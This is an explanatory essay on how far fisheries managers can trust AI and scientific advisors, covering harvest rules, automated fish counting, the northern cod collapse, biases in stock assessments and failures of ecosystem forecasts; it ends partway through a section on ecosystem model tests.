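# Trusting AI Advisors in Complex Adaptive Systems: Lessons from Fisheries and Ecosystem Management

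## What does an advisor face in a system that reacts to its advice?

Fisheries managers decide how many fish people may catch, and where and how, so that enough remain to breed. Governments that manage large commercial fisheries usually consult scientists first, and for decades those scientists have based their advice on mathematical models of fish populations. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now count fish in underwater video, and researchers have trained others, so far only in simulation, to choose how much of a population to catch each year. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, describe similar problems for dam operators who release water into a river and for agencies that set duck-hunting quotas. In all these cases the system responds to how it is managed, so this year's decision changes the conditions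 that next year's advice must account for.

### Fisheries as complex adaptive systems

A complex adaptive system has many parts that change their behavior in response to each other and to intervention. Suppose a regulator halves the quota for cod. More cod survive the year, and they eat more of the smaller fish and shrimp on the same grounds. Crews with boats to pay off turn to haddock, or keep fishing and throw the surplus cod overboard. The next survey finds more cod, the crews press for a larger quota, and the regulator has to set a new quota for a fishery that the first cut has already changed. When an action changes the conditions for the next action in this way, the process is called feedback.

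*Governing fisheries as complex adaptive systems* (CERMES, 2006), a policy brief from the University of the West Indies, describes the governing system as one of the things a fishery responds to. When regulators restrict fishing gear, for instance, fishers find ways around the restriction and defeat its purpose. The brief concludes that fisheries are neither predictable nor controllable, and that managers should rely less on control and more on helping fishers and communities organize themselves. It offers general examples but no measured cases. It also grants that managers can rely more on regulation in fisheries with few species, few boats and good data, which are mostly large-scale.

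Some feedback stabilizes a system. When fish become scarce, a trip may no longer pay for its fuel, so boats stay in port and fishing pressure falls. Other feedback makes a bad situation worse. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, give the example of small-scale fisheries where poverty leads to overfishing, which then drives people to destructive methods such as dynamite. Such systems also commonly have time lags and thresholds. Past a threshold, a little more pressure can cause a large change, and returning the pressure to its old level may not reverse it.

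### From survey to catch and back

A stock is a fish population that managers treat as one unit. Many stocks go through the same cycle every year. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES, 2025) issues annual advice on 200 to 250 fishing opportunities in the Northeast Atlantic and the Baltic Sea alone.

The cycle begins with a survey. In the summer of 2025, two chartered fishing boats trawled the Gulf of Alaska for the US government, towing a standard net for 15 minutes at a time. They sampled 431 stations that scientists had picked at random within depth bands, and the teams on board measured more than 136,000 fish. According to *Report on Groundfish Activities by AFSC in 2025* (McDermott, Echave and Tribuzio, 2026), the survey team released the checked data on 1 September and briefed the regional council's expert group that month.

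The next step is the stock assessment, an estimate of the stock's size and of how hard people are fishing it. NOAA Fisheries (2024), the US fisheries agency, teaches new council members that an assessment should determine the stock's condition and the level of catch it can sustain. Scientists fit a model to the data to find the past stock sizes and death rates from fishing that best match the surveys, the recorded catches and the biology of the fish. *Stock Assessment Basics*, a public guide, compares these models to weather forecasting models. The mathematics is comparable, but a fishing fleet, unlike a storm, can change course because of the forecast. Most assessments rest on a mechanistic model, whose equations describe biological processes such as birth, growth and predation. A nonparametric model takes its form from the data instead of from equations written beforehand.

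The advice that follows from the assessment is often a single number. The Institute of Marine Research's *Advice on fishing opportunities for northern shrimp (Pandalus borealis)* recommends a catch of no more than 83,000 tonnes in the Barents Sea in 2026. For North Sea cod, the advised catch that year is zero. WeAreAquaculture's *ICES advises zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026* reports ICES's warning that even a complete closure might not prevent further decline.

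Scientists advise on the total allowable catch (TAC), the legal limit on a season's catch from a stock, but they do not set it. In the European Union, the Commission proposes TACs using ICES advice as a guide. Member states then negotiate among themselves and with neighbors such as Norway and the United Kingdom, weighing jobs and income against the biology, as SLU's *Expertise for international fishery management* explains. In the United States, a regional council recommends catch limits and the national agency approves them. NOAA Fisheries (2019), in its framework for that process, acknowledges the time lags between science and management and the inherent uncertainty of assessments. The fleet then takes its catch, and the next survey samples the remaining stock.

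Information often arrives late, and sometimes it never arrives. A government shutdown delayed the assessment of arrowtooth flounder in the Gulf of Alaska from November 2025 to September 2026. Alaska's longline survey, which tracks sablefish, did not run in 2024, partly because fish prices had slumped. The contractor covered its costs by selling the fish it caught on the survey, and the two sides could not agree on new terms. McDermott and colleagues note that strong recruitment, when many young fish join the stock in a year, can flood the market with small, cheap sablefish. An abundance of sablefish may therefore have contributed to the survey's cancellation by lowering prices.

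Even a completed survey can leave it unclear whether a fish population is growing or shrinking. In 2025, the bottom trawl survey of the eastern Bering Sea put the biomass (total weight) of walleye pollock 30% below its 2024 level. Echo sounders on the same two boats, which detect pollock higher in the water, gave an index 24% above its 2024 level. Both readings can be right if the fish had moved up off the seabed. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each reading in the assessment, and the catch limit depends on that choice.

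### How an estimate becomes a catch, and how error grows

A harvest rule is a formula that turns observations of the stock into a catch limit or an exploitation rate, the share of the stock that people catch in a year. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex*, fishery settings, give the standard form. Write *B* for the estimated biomass of the stock and *U* for the exploitation rate:

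$$
U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } B < X_1 \\[4pt] Y_2 \times \dfrac{B - X_1}{X_2 - X_1} & \text{if } X_1 \le B \le X_2 \\[4pt] Y_2 & \text{if } B > X_2 \end{cases}
$$

Nobody fishes when the stock's biomass is below X1. The harvest rate rises in a straight line from zero at X1 to Y2 at X2, and stays at Y2 above that. If X1 is 20,000 tonnes, X2 is 40,000 tonnes and Y2 is 0.2, a stock of 30,000 tonnes is halfway between X1 and X2, so the rate is 0.1 and the catch is 3,000 tonnes.

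The rule uses an estimate of the stock, since nobody knows its true size. Suppose the assessment puts those 30,000 tonnes at 36,000, an error of 20%. The rate rises to 0.16, and the fleet may take 16% of 36,000 tonnes, or 5,760 tonnes. The 20% error nearly doubles the allowed catch because, on the slope, the estimate affects both the rate and the biomass that the rate multiplies.

The damage from an overestimate builds up over several years. If a stock of 100,000 tonnes grows by 10% a year, a 10% catch takes exactly the growth and the stock holds steady. But if the assessment overestimates the stock by half, at 150,000 tonnes, the same 10% becomes 15,000 tonnes, and 95,000 tonnes remain after one year. The smaller stock grows by only 9,500 tonnes the next year, so a second catch of 15,000 tonnes shrinks it by more than the first did. If the assessments miss the decline and the TAC stays the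 same, about 20,000 tonnes remain after ten years, and in the twelfth year the fleet cannot fill its quota. If each new assessment reflects the decline but is still too high by half, the stock shrinks by 5% a year, to about 60,000 tonnes after ten years. Real stocks often grow faster once fishing has thinned them, which would slow both declines. Overestimates of this kind came before the collapse of Newfoundland's northern cod.

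The rule can mislead even when the estimate is accurate. Many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones, and a rule that uses only total biomass sets the same rate for both. The values of X1, X2 and Y2 also become outdated. Managers often derive them from the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support year after year, which shifts with changes in prey, predators and climate. ICES considers its reference points for this yield valid for no more than about 5 to 10 years.

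### Four jobs for an AI system

An AI system in this cycle can count fish, forecast what the stock will do, recommend an action such as this year's catch, or set the rule that determines each year's catch. The later jobs in this list are harder to check. A second person can recount the fish in a video, and anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. After a recommendation, a manager can see what followed the catch the fleet actually took, but not what would have followed a different one. Judging a harvest rule may take decades.

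AI already does some of the counting. FISHBIO (2026), a fisheries consultancy, lists automated fish counting among current uses in California's Delta. The Leibniz Centre for Tropical Marine Research (2026) describes programs that identify the catch aboard fishing vessels and others that detect dolphins in time to keep them out of the nets. In Alaska, a program that reviews video of longline catches was moving from research toward routine use in 2025, but government scientists paused the work when funding lapsed.

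The accuracy of the counts depends on the fish. *Efficiency and Accuracy Assessment of an Automated Image Classifier for Commercially Important Fish Species* (Acharya, Guenther and colleagues, 2026) compared a program with human experts on 357 underwater videos from the Gulf survey of reef fish. For ten commercial species, the experts counted 4,303 fish, while the program counted 2,472 at the setting that agreed with them best. The program rarely reported a fish that was not there, but it took 167 minutes per video on average, compared with 36 for the experts. The team advised against using the program's raw output.

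The program's undercount varied widely by species. Its total for red snapper was 905, against the experts' 947, but it found only 47 of 258 greater amberjack. It also matched the experts less often in videos with more species. Scientists could correct for a steady undercount and would still see the trend. But this program's error changes with the mix of species on a reef, and scientists assessing the stock could mistake that for a change in the stock itself.

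Forecasting is less advanced. The Leibniz Centre for Tropical Marine Research warns that a model that predicts fish abundance can be misleading if it was built on incomplete or biased data. The method being tested for Gulf of Alaska pollock is a statistical model for which scientists first map the likely causes, rather than a machine-learning system in the usual sense. A research version cut the unexplained variation in recruitment by 71% compared with the assessment then in use.

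Using AI to recommend catches or set harvest rules is still only a proposal. Chapman and colleagues distinguish prediction from advice, since a program may predict that a lake or a stock is close to a tipping point without recommending a quota. They propose using reinforcement learning (RL) to produce such advice. RL trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained harvest rules this way on simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, but managers of the real lakes in Alberta still set total allowable catches (TACs) from autumn net surveys. *Integrating AI into fisheries management to improve socio-ecological decision making* (Hunter, 2026) cites a review of AI in fisheries that found little work on "control", the rules and measures that directly limit fishing.

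Several of these sources support keeping at least part of the gap. FISHBIO holds that AI should never make management decisions. The Leibniz Centre for Tropical Marine Research includes quota allocation among the tasks that AI could support, provided it strengthens human judgment and does not replace it. That condition is hard to meet. A manager who signs a TAC of 15,000 tonnes has legally made the decision, but if the manager cannot independently tell whether 10,000 would have been right, the advisor effectively made it.

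Fisheries managers deferred to advisors long before AI, acting on conclusions they had not reached independently, because few of them can rebuild a stock assessment themselves. They also cannot wait for certainty, because the season opens on a fixed date and keeping last year's total allowable catch (TAC) is itself a decision about how many fish to kill. Managers therefore have to decide when to act on a recommendation that nobody can fully check, whether it comes from a trained program or a conventional model.

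## Why did scientific advice fail on Newfoundland's northern cod?

Northern cod live between southern Labrador and the northern Grand Bank of Newfoundland. For most of the 1980s, Canadian fisheries managers acted on advice about the stock that they could not check, and government scientists were greatly overestimating its size. The scientists corrected the estimate in early 1989, but the government cut the catch by far less than the correction implied. It closed the fishery in 1992.

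### A recovery that seemed to prove the advice right

People have fished northern cod since about 1481. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, puts the average catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year. European and Soviet trawlers then began fishing the dense schools that gather offshore to spawn. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell steeply as the stock declined. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles and set about rebuilding the stock.

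The plan relied on a target fishing rate called F0.1. Heavier fishing takes more weight from each year's young fish, but each increase adds less than the last. F0.1 is the rate at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much as it would in an unfished stock. For northern cod it was 0.20 on the scale assessment scientists use, which means taking about 18% of the harvestable stock each year. At first the scientists advised an even lower rate. In 1983 they judged that the spawning stock had reached the goal of at least 1.2 million tonnes, and they raised their advice to F0.1. The total allowable catch rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984 and stayed there through 1988. Investors and fishermen came to expect that the stock would support them indefinitely.

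The stock grew until 1984, which made the strategy look successful. But Harris's panel concluded that the fleets had been fishing at at least double the target rate since 1977. Strong recruitment had hidden the effect. Few fish were born in 1983 and 1984, and the stock began to shrink as they reached catchable size.

### How the 1987 estimate came out too high

In 1991 three government scientists, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, published their own account of the error, *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. It begins with the spring 1987 assessment, which two of them had written. That assessment estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over, with fishing close to the target rate. The paper's text gives the target catch for 1988 as about 290,000 tonnes, but its abstract gives 266,000. The larger figure is more likely to be the advice,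 because the text describes it as about 10% above recent total allowable catches, and 266,000 tonnes was the total allowable catch already in force.

By 1990 the scientists had concluded that the 1986 biomass was about 900,000 tonnes, only about 60% of the earlier estimate. With an overestimate that large, a catch meant to take 18% of the stock takes 30%.

The method left room for such an error. Scientists reconstructed the stock by counting the fish of each age that the fleets had landed and adding an allowance for natural deaths. This works well for fish born long ago, because most of them are dead. For the latest year, when most of the fish are still in the sea, the scientists had to choose a fishing rate, and the stock estimate depended heavily on it. In Harris's example, a catch of 150,000 tonnes implies a stock of 600,000 tonnes if the fleet caught 25% of the fish, but a million tonnes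 if it caught only 15%.

The scientists chose the rate using two indices of abundance: how much commercial trawlers caught for a given effort, and how many cod a government research vessel caught in its autumn survey. Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. The scientists attributed this mainly to growth in the stock, but part of the increase came from changes in the fleet. Canadian trawlers had only recently replaced most of the foreign ones, and their crews were learning the grounds and acquiring better equipment. They also fished largely on winter spawning schools, where catches can stay high while the stock as a whole declines.

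The review panel tested how much the early years of data affected the estimated 1988 fishing rate for older cod. Using commercial data alone, it calculated the rate with later and later starting years. Data from 1978 onward gave a rate of 0.34, data from 1982 onward gave 0.48, and data from 1986 onward gave 0.45, close to the government's eventual estimate. Including the years when the fleet was improving fastest had made the stock look more lightly fished than it was.

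The research survey always indicated a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two, although Baird and colleagues acknowledge that they had no justification for the weight they gave either one. Taking the midpoint removes the error only when the two indices are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. If the survey is right and the catch rates imply twice as many fish, the midpoint is still 50% too high. Statistics did not settle the choice either, because the scientists' three criteria for a good fit nearly always favored different fishing rates, and they did not apply the same criterion every year.

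The survey also had problems. It found few cod in 1984 and 1985, when the water near the bottom was the coldest since the surveys began. Survey catches of some lightly fished flatfish had also declined, so the scientists suspected that the cold had kept fish away from the net. Those two cod readings probably were too low, as a later analysis also concluded. But discounting them made it easier to believe the 1986 survey, which found far more cod than any before it.

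The scientists knew that the stock could not have grown in one year by as much as the 1986 survey suggested, but they still gave that survey great weight in a series only nine years long. The high reading also brought the survey results much closer to the catch rates, so the disagreement that should have worried the scientists shrank just when the estimate was most misleading. The panel later concluded that a change in the survey's dates had probably caused the high reading. Cod move offshore in autumn, so the timing of a survey can affect what share of them it samples.

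### The warnings of 1986

Some people had recognized the problem before the 1987 assessment. Inshore fishermen, who use traps, lines and small nets near the coast, were catching less and blamed the offshore trawlers. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich describe in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* how the government's scientific advisory committee met in November 1986 to consider such doubts. George Winters, who headed a division of the fisheries department's own laboratory, told the meeting that assessments had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too much on trawler catch rates. He also objected to using the midpoint, arguing that both indices might be too high, or that only one might be wrong, in which case the scientists should discard it unless they could measure its error.

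Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland reached a similar conclusion that year in a review for an association of inshore fishermen. Department officials dismissed the review as superficial and biased. Yet in November the advisory committee accepted that past assessments had been too high and that fishing had run at about twice the target. When estimates are repeatedly revised in one direction, which scientists call retrospective error, the pattern suggests that the newest estimate may be wrong in the same way. The committee described the uncertainty as "not unusual" for cod and repeated the growth figures from its June assessment. It also asked for studies of catch rates and discarded fish, but the high result of the 1986 survey seemed to remove the urgency.

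The fishermen's falling inshore catches were weaker evidence than they may seem in hindsight, because catches can also fall when cod stay offshore in cold water. Some government scientists favored that explanation. Winters had tested the alternative, offshore trawling, and found that inshore catches tended to fall when trawlers took a larger share of the stock. That result could have prompted further investigation, whichever explanation was correct.

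### What the government did with the corrected estimate

In autumn 1988 the scientists adopted a more objective way of fitting the model to the indices. It showed that the 1986 survey was a large outlier, and data from 1988 confirmed this within months. In early 1989 they calculated that fishing at the target rate would now allow a catch of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous total allowable catch (TAC). The government set the TAC at 235,000 tonnes, 88% above the target catch and only 12% below the previous year's TAC.

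The government had some basis for that number, since by the new estimate a catch of 235,000 tonnes would leave the stock about as large at the end of 1989 as at the beginning. The minister gave up a year of rebuilding to avoid a sudden cut, while relying on an estimate that had just changed drastically. Harris calls the TAC a temporary expedient. The minister appointed the review panel at the same time. The fleets later reported a catch of about 250,000 tonnes.

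The scientists and the government were therefore responsible for different parts of the overfishing. Through 1988, managers largely followed the advice, and even set the 1988 TAC below the 290,000 tonnes that the target rate seemed to allow. Most of the excess catch in those years resulted from the scientific error, although foreign fleets outside the 200-mile limit also exceeded their quotas. In 1989 the government knew the stock was smaller than previously estimated but chose a catch well above the target.

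In its February 1990 report, the panel estimated the fishing rate at 0.45 or higher and urged an immediate cut to 0.30 or below, then to 0.20 as soon as feasible. It also wrote that the stock's survival was under no immediate threat. The panel included experts from the United States and Britain, and its members had checked the estimates with other models. But those models used the same catch and survey data, so the panel's independence offered limited protection against errors in those data.

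Responsibility for the next decision was more mixed. The advisory committee calculated that the target rate allowed a catch of 100,000 tonnes in 1991, but advised that fishing did not need to be reduced to the target that year. A committee of industry and government representatives then dropped the 100,000-tonne option and debated catches of 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes. According to Hutchings and colleagues, this second committee had little information about the risk of each. The minister chose 190,000 tonnes.

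Hutchings and colleagues blame a system in which scientists worked inside a political department and had to present a consensus. The department withheld survey data from its own scientists who did not normally take part in the assessments. In 1995 it formally reprimanded a scientist who had told a newspaper that overfishing, not seals or the environment, had destroyed the stocks. That year officials also edited a public report to remove a sentence calling seals and environmental conditions unlikely causes of cod deaths in the Gulf of St. Lawrence.

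This is good evidence that the department controlled what the public heard, but weaker evidence that political pressure raised the 1987 estimate. The best-documented incidents came after the collapse, and none shows an official telling scientists to raise the number. The technical errors are enough to explain the overestimate, though political pressure may better explain why doubts about it had so little effect.

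### Were catch rates to blame?

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse, although catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years. He re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone to test what many fisheries scientists had concluded from the collapse, that commercial catch rates are a dangerous guide to a stock's size and that governments must pay for independent surveys.

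The two positions are closer than they appear, because catch rates can inflate an estimate without being the main reason a stock collapses. The highest single reading behind the 1987 assessment came from the research survey, so dropping the commercial data would not have removed that error. By 1989 the scientists had corrected much of the overestimate, so the overestimate cannot explain why the total allowable catch remained above the target.

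Researchers also disagree about how much of the collapse fishing caused. Hutchings and colleagues consider it the main cause. In the government's current model, natural deaths rose sharply between 1992 and 1994, to a rate that would kill more than 90% of cod within a year. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, had collapsed in 1991. However, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) acknowledges that some of those deaths may have been unreported catches. Even if hunger killed many of the cod, the 1987 assessment had already overestimated the stock.

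### The moratorium and its cost

The government announced a moratorium on commercial fishing for northern cod in July 1992. It expected the closure to last two years and planned income support for fishers on that basis. It forecast that the spawning stock would grow more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. The stock would have had to more than double every year, but the published estimates that Hutchings and colleagues collected put its growth at 9 to 19% a year. At those rates, a sixfold increase takes roughly 10 to 21 years.

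The moratorium lasted 32 years, although small inshore fisheries operated in most of those years. The spawning stock had fallen nearly a hundredfold. Reported catches fell from about 250,000 tonnes in 1989 to 4,436 tonnes in 2015. When the panel reported in 1990, most of the Newfoundland coastal communities built on cod still depended on it, so many people lost their livelihoods because of the scientists' error and the government's delay.

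### How much of the recovery is more fish?

In June 2026 the government declared northern cod healthy for the first time since the moratorium. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced a total allowable catch of 59,000 tonnes, up from 38,000. Canada places a stock in one of three zones by comparing its spawning biomass with two thresholds. A stock below the lower threshold, called the limit, is in the critical zone, where it is suffering serious harm. A stock between the two thresholds is in the cautious zone, and one above the upper threshold is in the healthy zone.

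Northern cod left the critical zone because the government lowered the limit that defines it. The fisheries department itself said that this, and not an increase in cod, had changed the stock's status. Until 2023 the limit was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. Scientists then extended the assessment model back to 1954 and adopted a new limit, 40% of the spawning biomass that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. The 2021 stock was 0.52 times the old limit but 1.16 times the new one, even though the new model estimated slightly fewer fish.

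The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) puts the old limit at roughly 40% above the new one, but the figures in the 2023 review imply that the old limit was about two and a half times the new one. The table shows the stock in successive assessments. The last column is each biomass divided by its multiple of the limit.

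| Assessment | Year of estimate | Spawning biomass (thousand tonnes) | Multiple of the limit | Implied limit (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model and limit | 2021 | 411 | 0.52 | 790 |
| 2023 review | 2021 | 368 | 1.16 | 317 |
| 2024 | 2024 | 342 | 1.24 | 276 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 524 | 2.02 | 259 |
| 2026 | 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | 238 |

From the first row to the last, estimated biomass rose by about a third and the limit fell by 70%, so most of the improvement in status came from the lower limit. Against the old limit, the 2026 stock would be at 0.69, still in the critical zone. The comparison is rough because the model also changed, but the models used before and after the 2023 review gave nearly the same history of spawning biomass since 1980.

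The limit has kept falling because it depends on how well cod survive and grow. When the model estimates more natural deaths, it also calculates that a smaller stock would produce the maximum yield, so the same number of fish looks healthier. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, 2025), a government scientist's paper for the 2023 review, recommended a limit based on recruitment instead. Under three assumptions about natural deaths, that limit varied by 48,000 tonnes, while the kind the reviewers adopted varied by about 260,000. The reviewers preferred theirs because it also accounts for how much spawning each young fish contributes over its life.

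The move into the healthy zone has more to do with actual growth in the stock. Government managers first set an upper line for northern cod in September 2025, at twice the limit. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025), a statement from a conservation group, objected that the new line was 270,000 tonnes below the old limit. But Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the spawning stock grew by 60% between 2024 and 2026, rising from just below the upper line in 2025 to above it in 2026. The assessment gives a 70% probability that the stock was above the line in 2026.

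That growth is uncertain. A year earlier, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) had found no growth since 2016 and put the 2022 stock at 541,000 tonnes. The 2026 assessment lowered the 2022 figure to 284,000 tonnes, which turned a flat trend into a rising one. The main change was in how scientists used data from tags, which they attach to live cod and fishermen return when they catch the fish. Returns had not risen with the catch, so the tags implied lighter fishing than the surveys and reported catches did. The scientists left out all tag data from 2020 onward, which stopped the estimates from shifting each year, but they do not know why the returns were low.

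As in 1987, the data sources conflicted and the scientists had to choose between them. This time they published the conflict and described their choice as an interim measure. They also warned that each assessment had tended to raise the stock's status by more than its biomass justified.

The government had better information about risk in 2026 than when it set the 1991 TAC. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* estimates the total catch under the new quota at more than 65,000 tonnes, including foreign and recreational fishing. For a catch of about 64,000 tonnes, the 2026 assessment gives a 44% chance that the stock will shrink by 2029 and a 5% chance that it will be in the critical zone. Keeping the catch at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes, as Oceans North (2026) had recommended, lowers those chances to 36% and 3%.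 According to the fishermen's union, quoted in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased* (2026), the new quota means a harvest rate of 12%, whereas the fleets of the late 1980s took about a third of the stock each year. The higher quota is therefore much less risky than the 1989 TAC was, provided the new biomass estimate is roughly right.

Cod on Newfoundland's south coast, which the government manages as a separate stock, have been in the critical zone since 2000. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, November 2026) reported that preliminary data put the stock at some of its lowest levels on record, with no sign of recovery. The main estimate of its spawning biomass was unavailable that year, and government scientists were preparing to review the rebuilding plan without it.

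## How often do ecosystem forecasts fail?

In 1987 Canadian scientists greatly overestimated the northern cod stock. Whether managers should expect errors like that depends on what they ask their advisors. Estimating the current number of fish is easiest. Forecasting next year's stock is harder, and forecasting how a whole food web will respond to an intervention is harder still.

### How wrong are stock assessments?

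Nobody knows a fish stock's true size, so scientists check old assessments against newer ones. For example, they can compare a 2010 assessment's estimate of that year's stock with a 2018 assessment's estimate of the 2010 stock, which uses eight more years of data. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) made 756 such comparisons for 230 stocks, which include most of the world's largest fisheries. They expressed each stock's size as a share of its historical maximum.

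On average, the old assessments put that share 11.5% higher than the latest ones did. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. Half of the old estimates fell between 0.90 and 1.32 times the latest figure, but 17% were more than 1.5 times the latest figure and 8.5% were more than double. The cod estimate was about 1.7 times the latest figure. By this measure, between one in twelve and one in six assessments overestimates by at least that much, so the cod error was unusually large but not extremely rare.

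The errors were worst for collapsed stocks, where they do the most harm. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for these stocks, which are below a tenth of their largest size, fell by half, while estimates for stocks at full size rose by 23%. Edgar and colleagues also found what they call phantom recoveries, in which a flat trend looks like a rising one because assessments of overfished stocks tend to be too high in the final year but not in earlier years. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, point out that a manager could reasonably conclude from such a trend that the stock can support higher catches. North Sea sole seemed to recover in 2018 and again in 2021, but neither recovery was real. According to *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024), a statement from GEOMAR, the German institute where Froese works, the mistaken advice kept catches high.

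Other fisheries scientists dispute the method. In West Hawaii Today's *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier* (2024), Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth calls the findings "invalid", partly because the newest assessments may be as wrong as the old ones. This objection is weaker against the 11.5% average, because errors in the newest assessments would roughly cancel across 230 stocks unless they were biased in one direction.

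The objection is stronger against the comparison of overfished and healthy stocks. Edgar and colleagues classed a stock as overfished if its newest assessment put it below 40% of its largest size. A stock whose newest estimate is too low by chance is more likely to be classed as overfished, and its older estimates will then look too high. The same effect would make older estimates of healthy stocks look too low, which is the pattern the team found. When they instead classed stocks by their condition five years earlier, the results changed little. But an assessment that is wrong about one year is usually wrong about nearby years, so some of the pattern may still come from how the stocks were classed.

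Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington raised further objections at a September 2024 meeting of US fisheries advisors. The minutes, *153rd Meeting of the Scientific and Statistical Committee* (Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, 2024), record his argument that assessment scientists already measure this kind of bias. If routine corrections had solved the problem, the bias should have shrunk over time, but Edgar and colleagues found no sign that it had. Hilborn also wanted them to use geometric means, which suit ratios, but the 11.5% figure is already a geometric mean.

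Their most striking but least certain estimate is that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, not the 13 that current assessments show. Nobody has observed the 11 extra collapses. The team inferred them by assuming that each stock's past bias would continue and calculating what assessments would show in ten years' time.

The sample also leaves out the fisheries that scientists know least about. Hilborn told the newspaper that about half of the world's fish stocks have no assessment.

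*Stock Assessment and End-to-End Ecosystem Models Alter Dynamics of Fisheries Data* (Storch, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) compared the data that went into models of the California Current with the models' outputs, and found that the outputs were more predictable. A forecaster who tests a method on assessment outputs will therefore tend to overrate it, and an AI system trained on them will learn from a record smoother than the real one.

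### Sockeye salmon and snow crab

Sockeye salmon hatch in fresh water, grow up at sea and mostly return to the Fraser River in British Columbia at age four. Government forecasters rely largely on how many adults spawned four years earlier. For 2009 they forecast a run of about 10.6 million fish, but about 1.5 million came. They had given the run a nine-in-ten chance of exceeding the low end of the official range, and it fell below that. For 2010 they forecast about 11.4 million, and more than 28 million came.

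The Cohen Commission (2012), a federal inquiry into the decline of Fraser sockeye, concluded that the main cause of the 2009 failure was probably poor conditions in coastal waters in 2007, when the young fish went to sea. A count of their parents could not have revealed the problem, which is one reason researchers later tried forecasting these runs with models that learn only from data.

The industry still plans around the forecast. Perishable News' *Wild BC Salmon Season Opens Amid Strongest Fraser River Sockeye Forecast* (June 2026) reported "renewed optimism" over a forecast of 7.5 million fish, the largest since 2018. A proportionally similar error to the one in 2009 would have meant a return of about 1 million fish, and one like the error in 2010 would have meant about 19 million.

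Snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea had one of the better monitoring programs in the world. Around 2018, surveys found unusually large numbers of young crab, and managers expected them to grow large enough to harvest. The total allowable catch rose from about 12,500 tonnes in the 2018–19 season to about 20,400 tonnes in 2020–21. The 2020 survey was canceled because of the pandemic. The 2021 survey found the stock at its lowest level on record, and in October 2022 Alaska closed the fishery for the first time.

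*The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab* (Szuwalski et al., 2023) estimates that more than 10 billion crabs disappeared after 2018. It links the deaths to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. Crabs need more food in warmer water, and the heat also crowded a very large population into a smaller area, so many probably starved. The surveys had correctly detected young crab, but the forecast failed because it assumed that they would die at about the usual rate.

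Both cases are well known because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show how often forecasts fail. They do show a kind of error that more careful counting would not have prevented. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* examines this kind of change across many stocks. The study measures a stock's productivity in a year as

$$
S(t) = B(t+1) - B(t) + C(t)
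$$

where *B* is the stock's biomass and *C* is the catch. If a stock falls from 100,000 to 95,000 tonnes while the fleet takes 10,000, it produced 5,000 tonnes that year. When productivity suddenly drops, a catch that was safe the year before can start to shrink the stock.

That finding fits Hilborn's view that stocks become overfished mainly because recruitment falls or fleets fish more than scientists advise, and less because assessments are biased. These causes can also combine, since an assessment based on a stock's past productivity will overestimate the stock if its productivity has fallen.

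### Can a model predict what an intervention will do?

A fisheries manager may also want to know how catching more of one species would affect the others. Scientists answer such questions with ecosystem models, which track several species at once. In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) tested a common type of ecosystem model under conditions that no real fishery could match.

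They used existing data from 110 microcosms, small laboratory ecosystems that each held three to five species of single-celled animals. The original experimenters had kept conditions under control and estimated the number of each species from video every day for 19 days. To these counts Botelho and colleagues fitted the generalized Lotka–Volterra model:

$$
\frac{1}{n_i}\frac{dn_i}{dt} = r_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,n_j
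$$

The left side is the growth rate of species *i* per individual. On the right, *r* is its growth rate when alone, and each *a* is the effect that one individual of species *j* has on it. A negative *a* means that *j* harms *i*, for instance by eating it. Including the starting population sizes, the model has 15 unknown values for three species and 35 for five.

Many different sets of values fitted the data about equally well, so the team kept 500 versions of the model for each microcosm. They then ran three tests:

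| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit the model to the first 18 days and forecast day 19 | None of the 50 best-fitting versions came within 25% for every species |
| Simulate pushing one species down and ask whether each other species rises or falls | In 91% of cases, fewer than 85% of the versions agreed |
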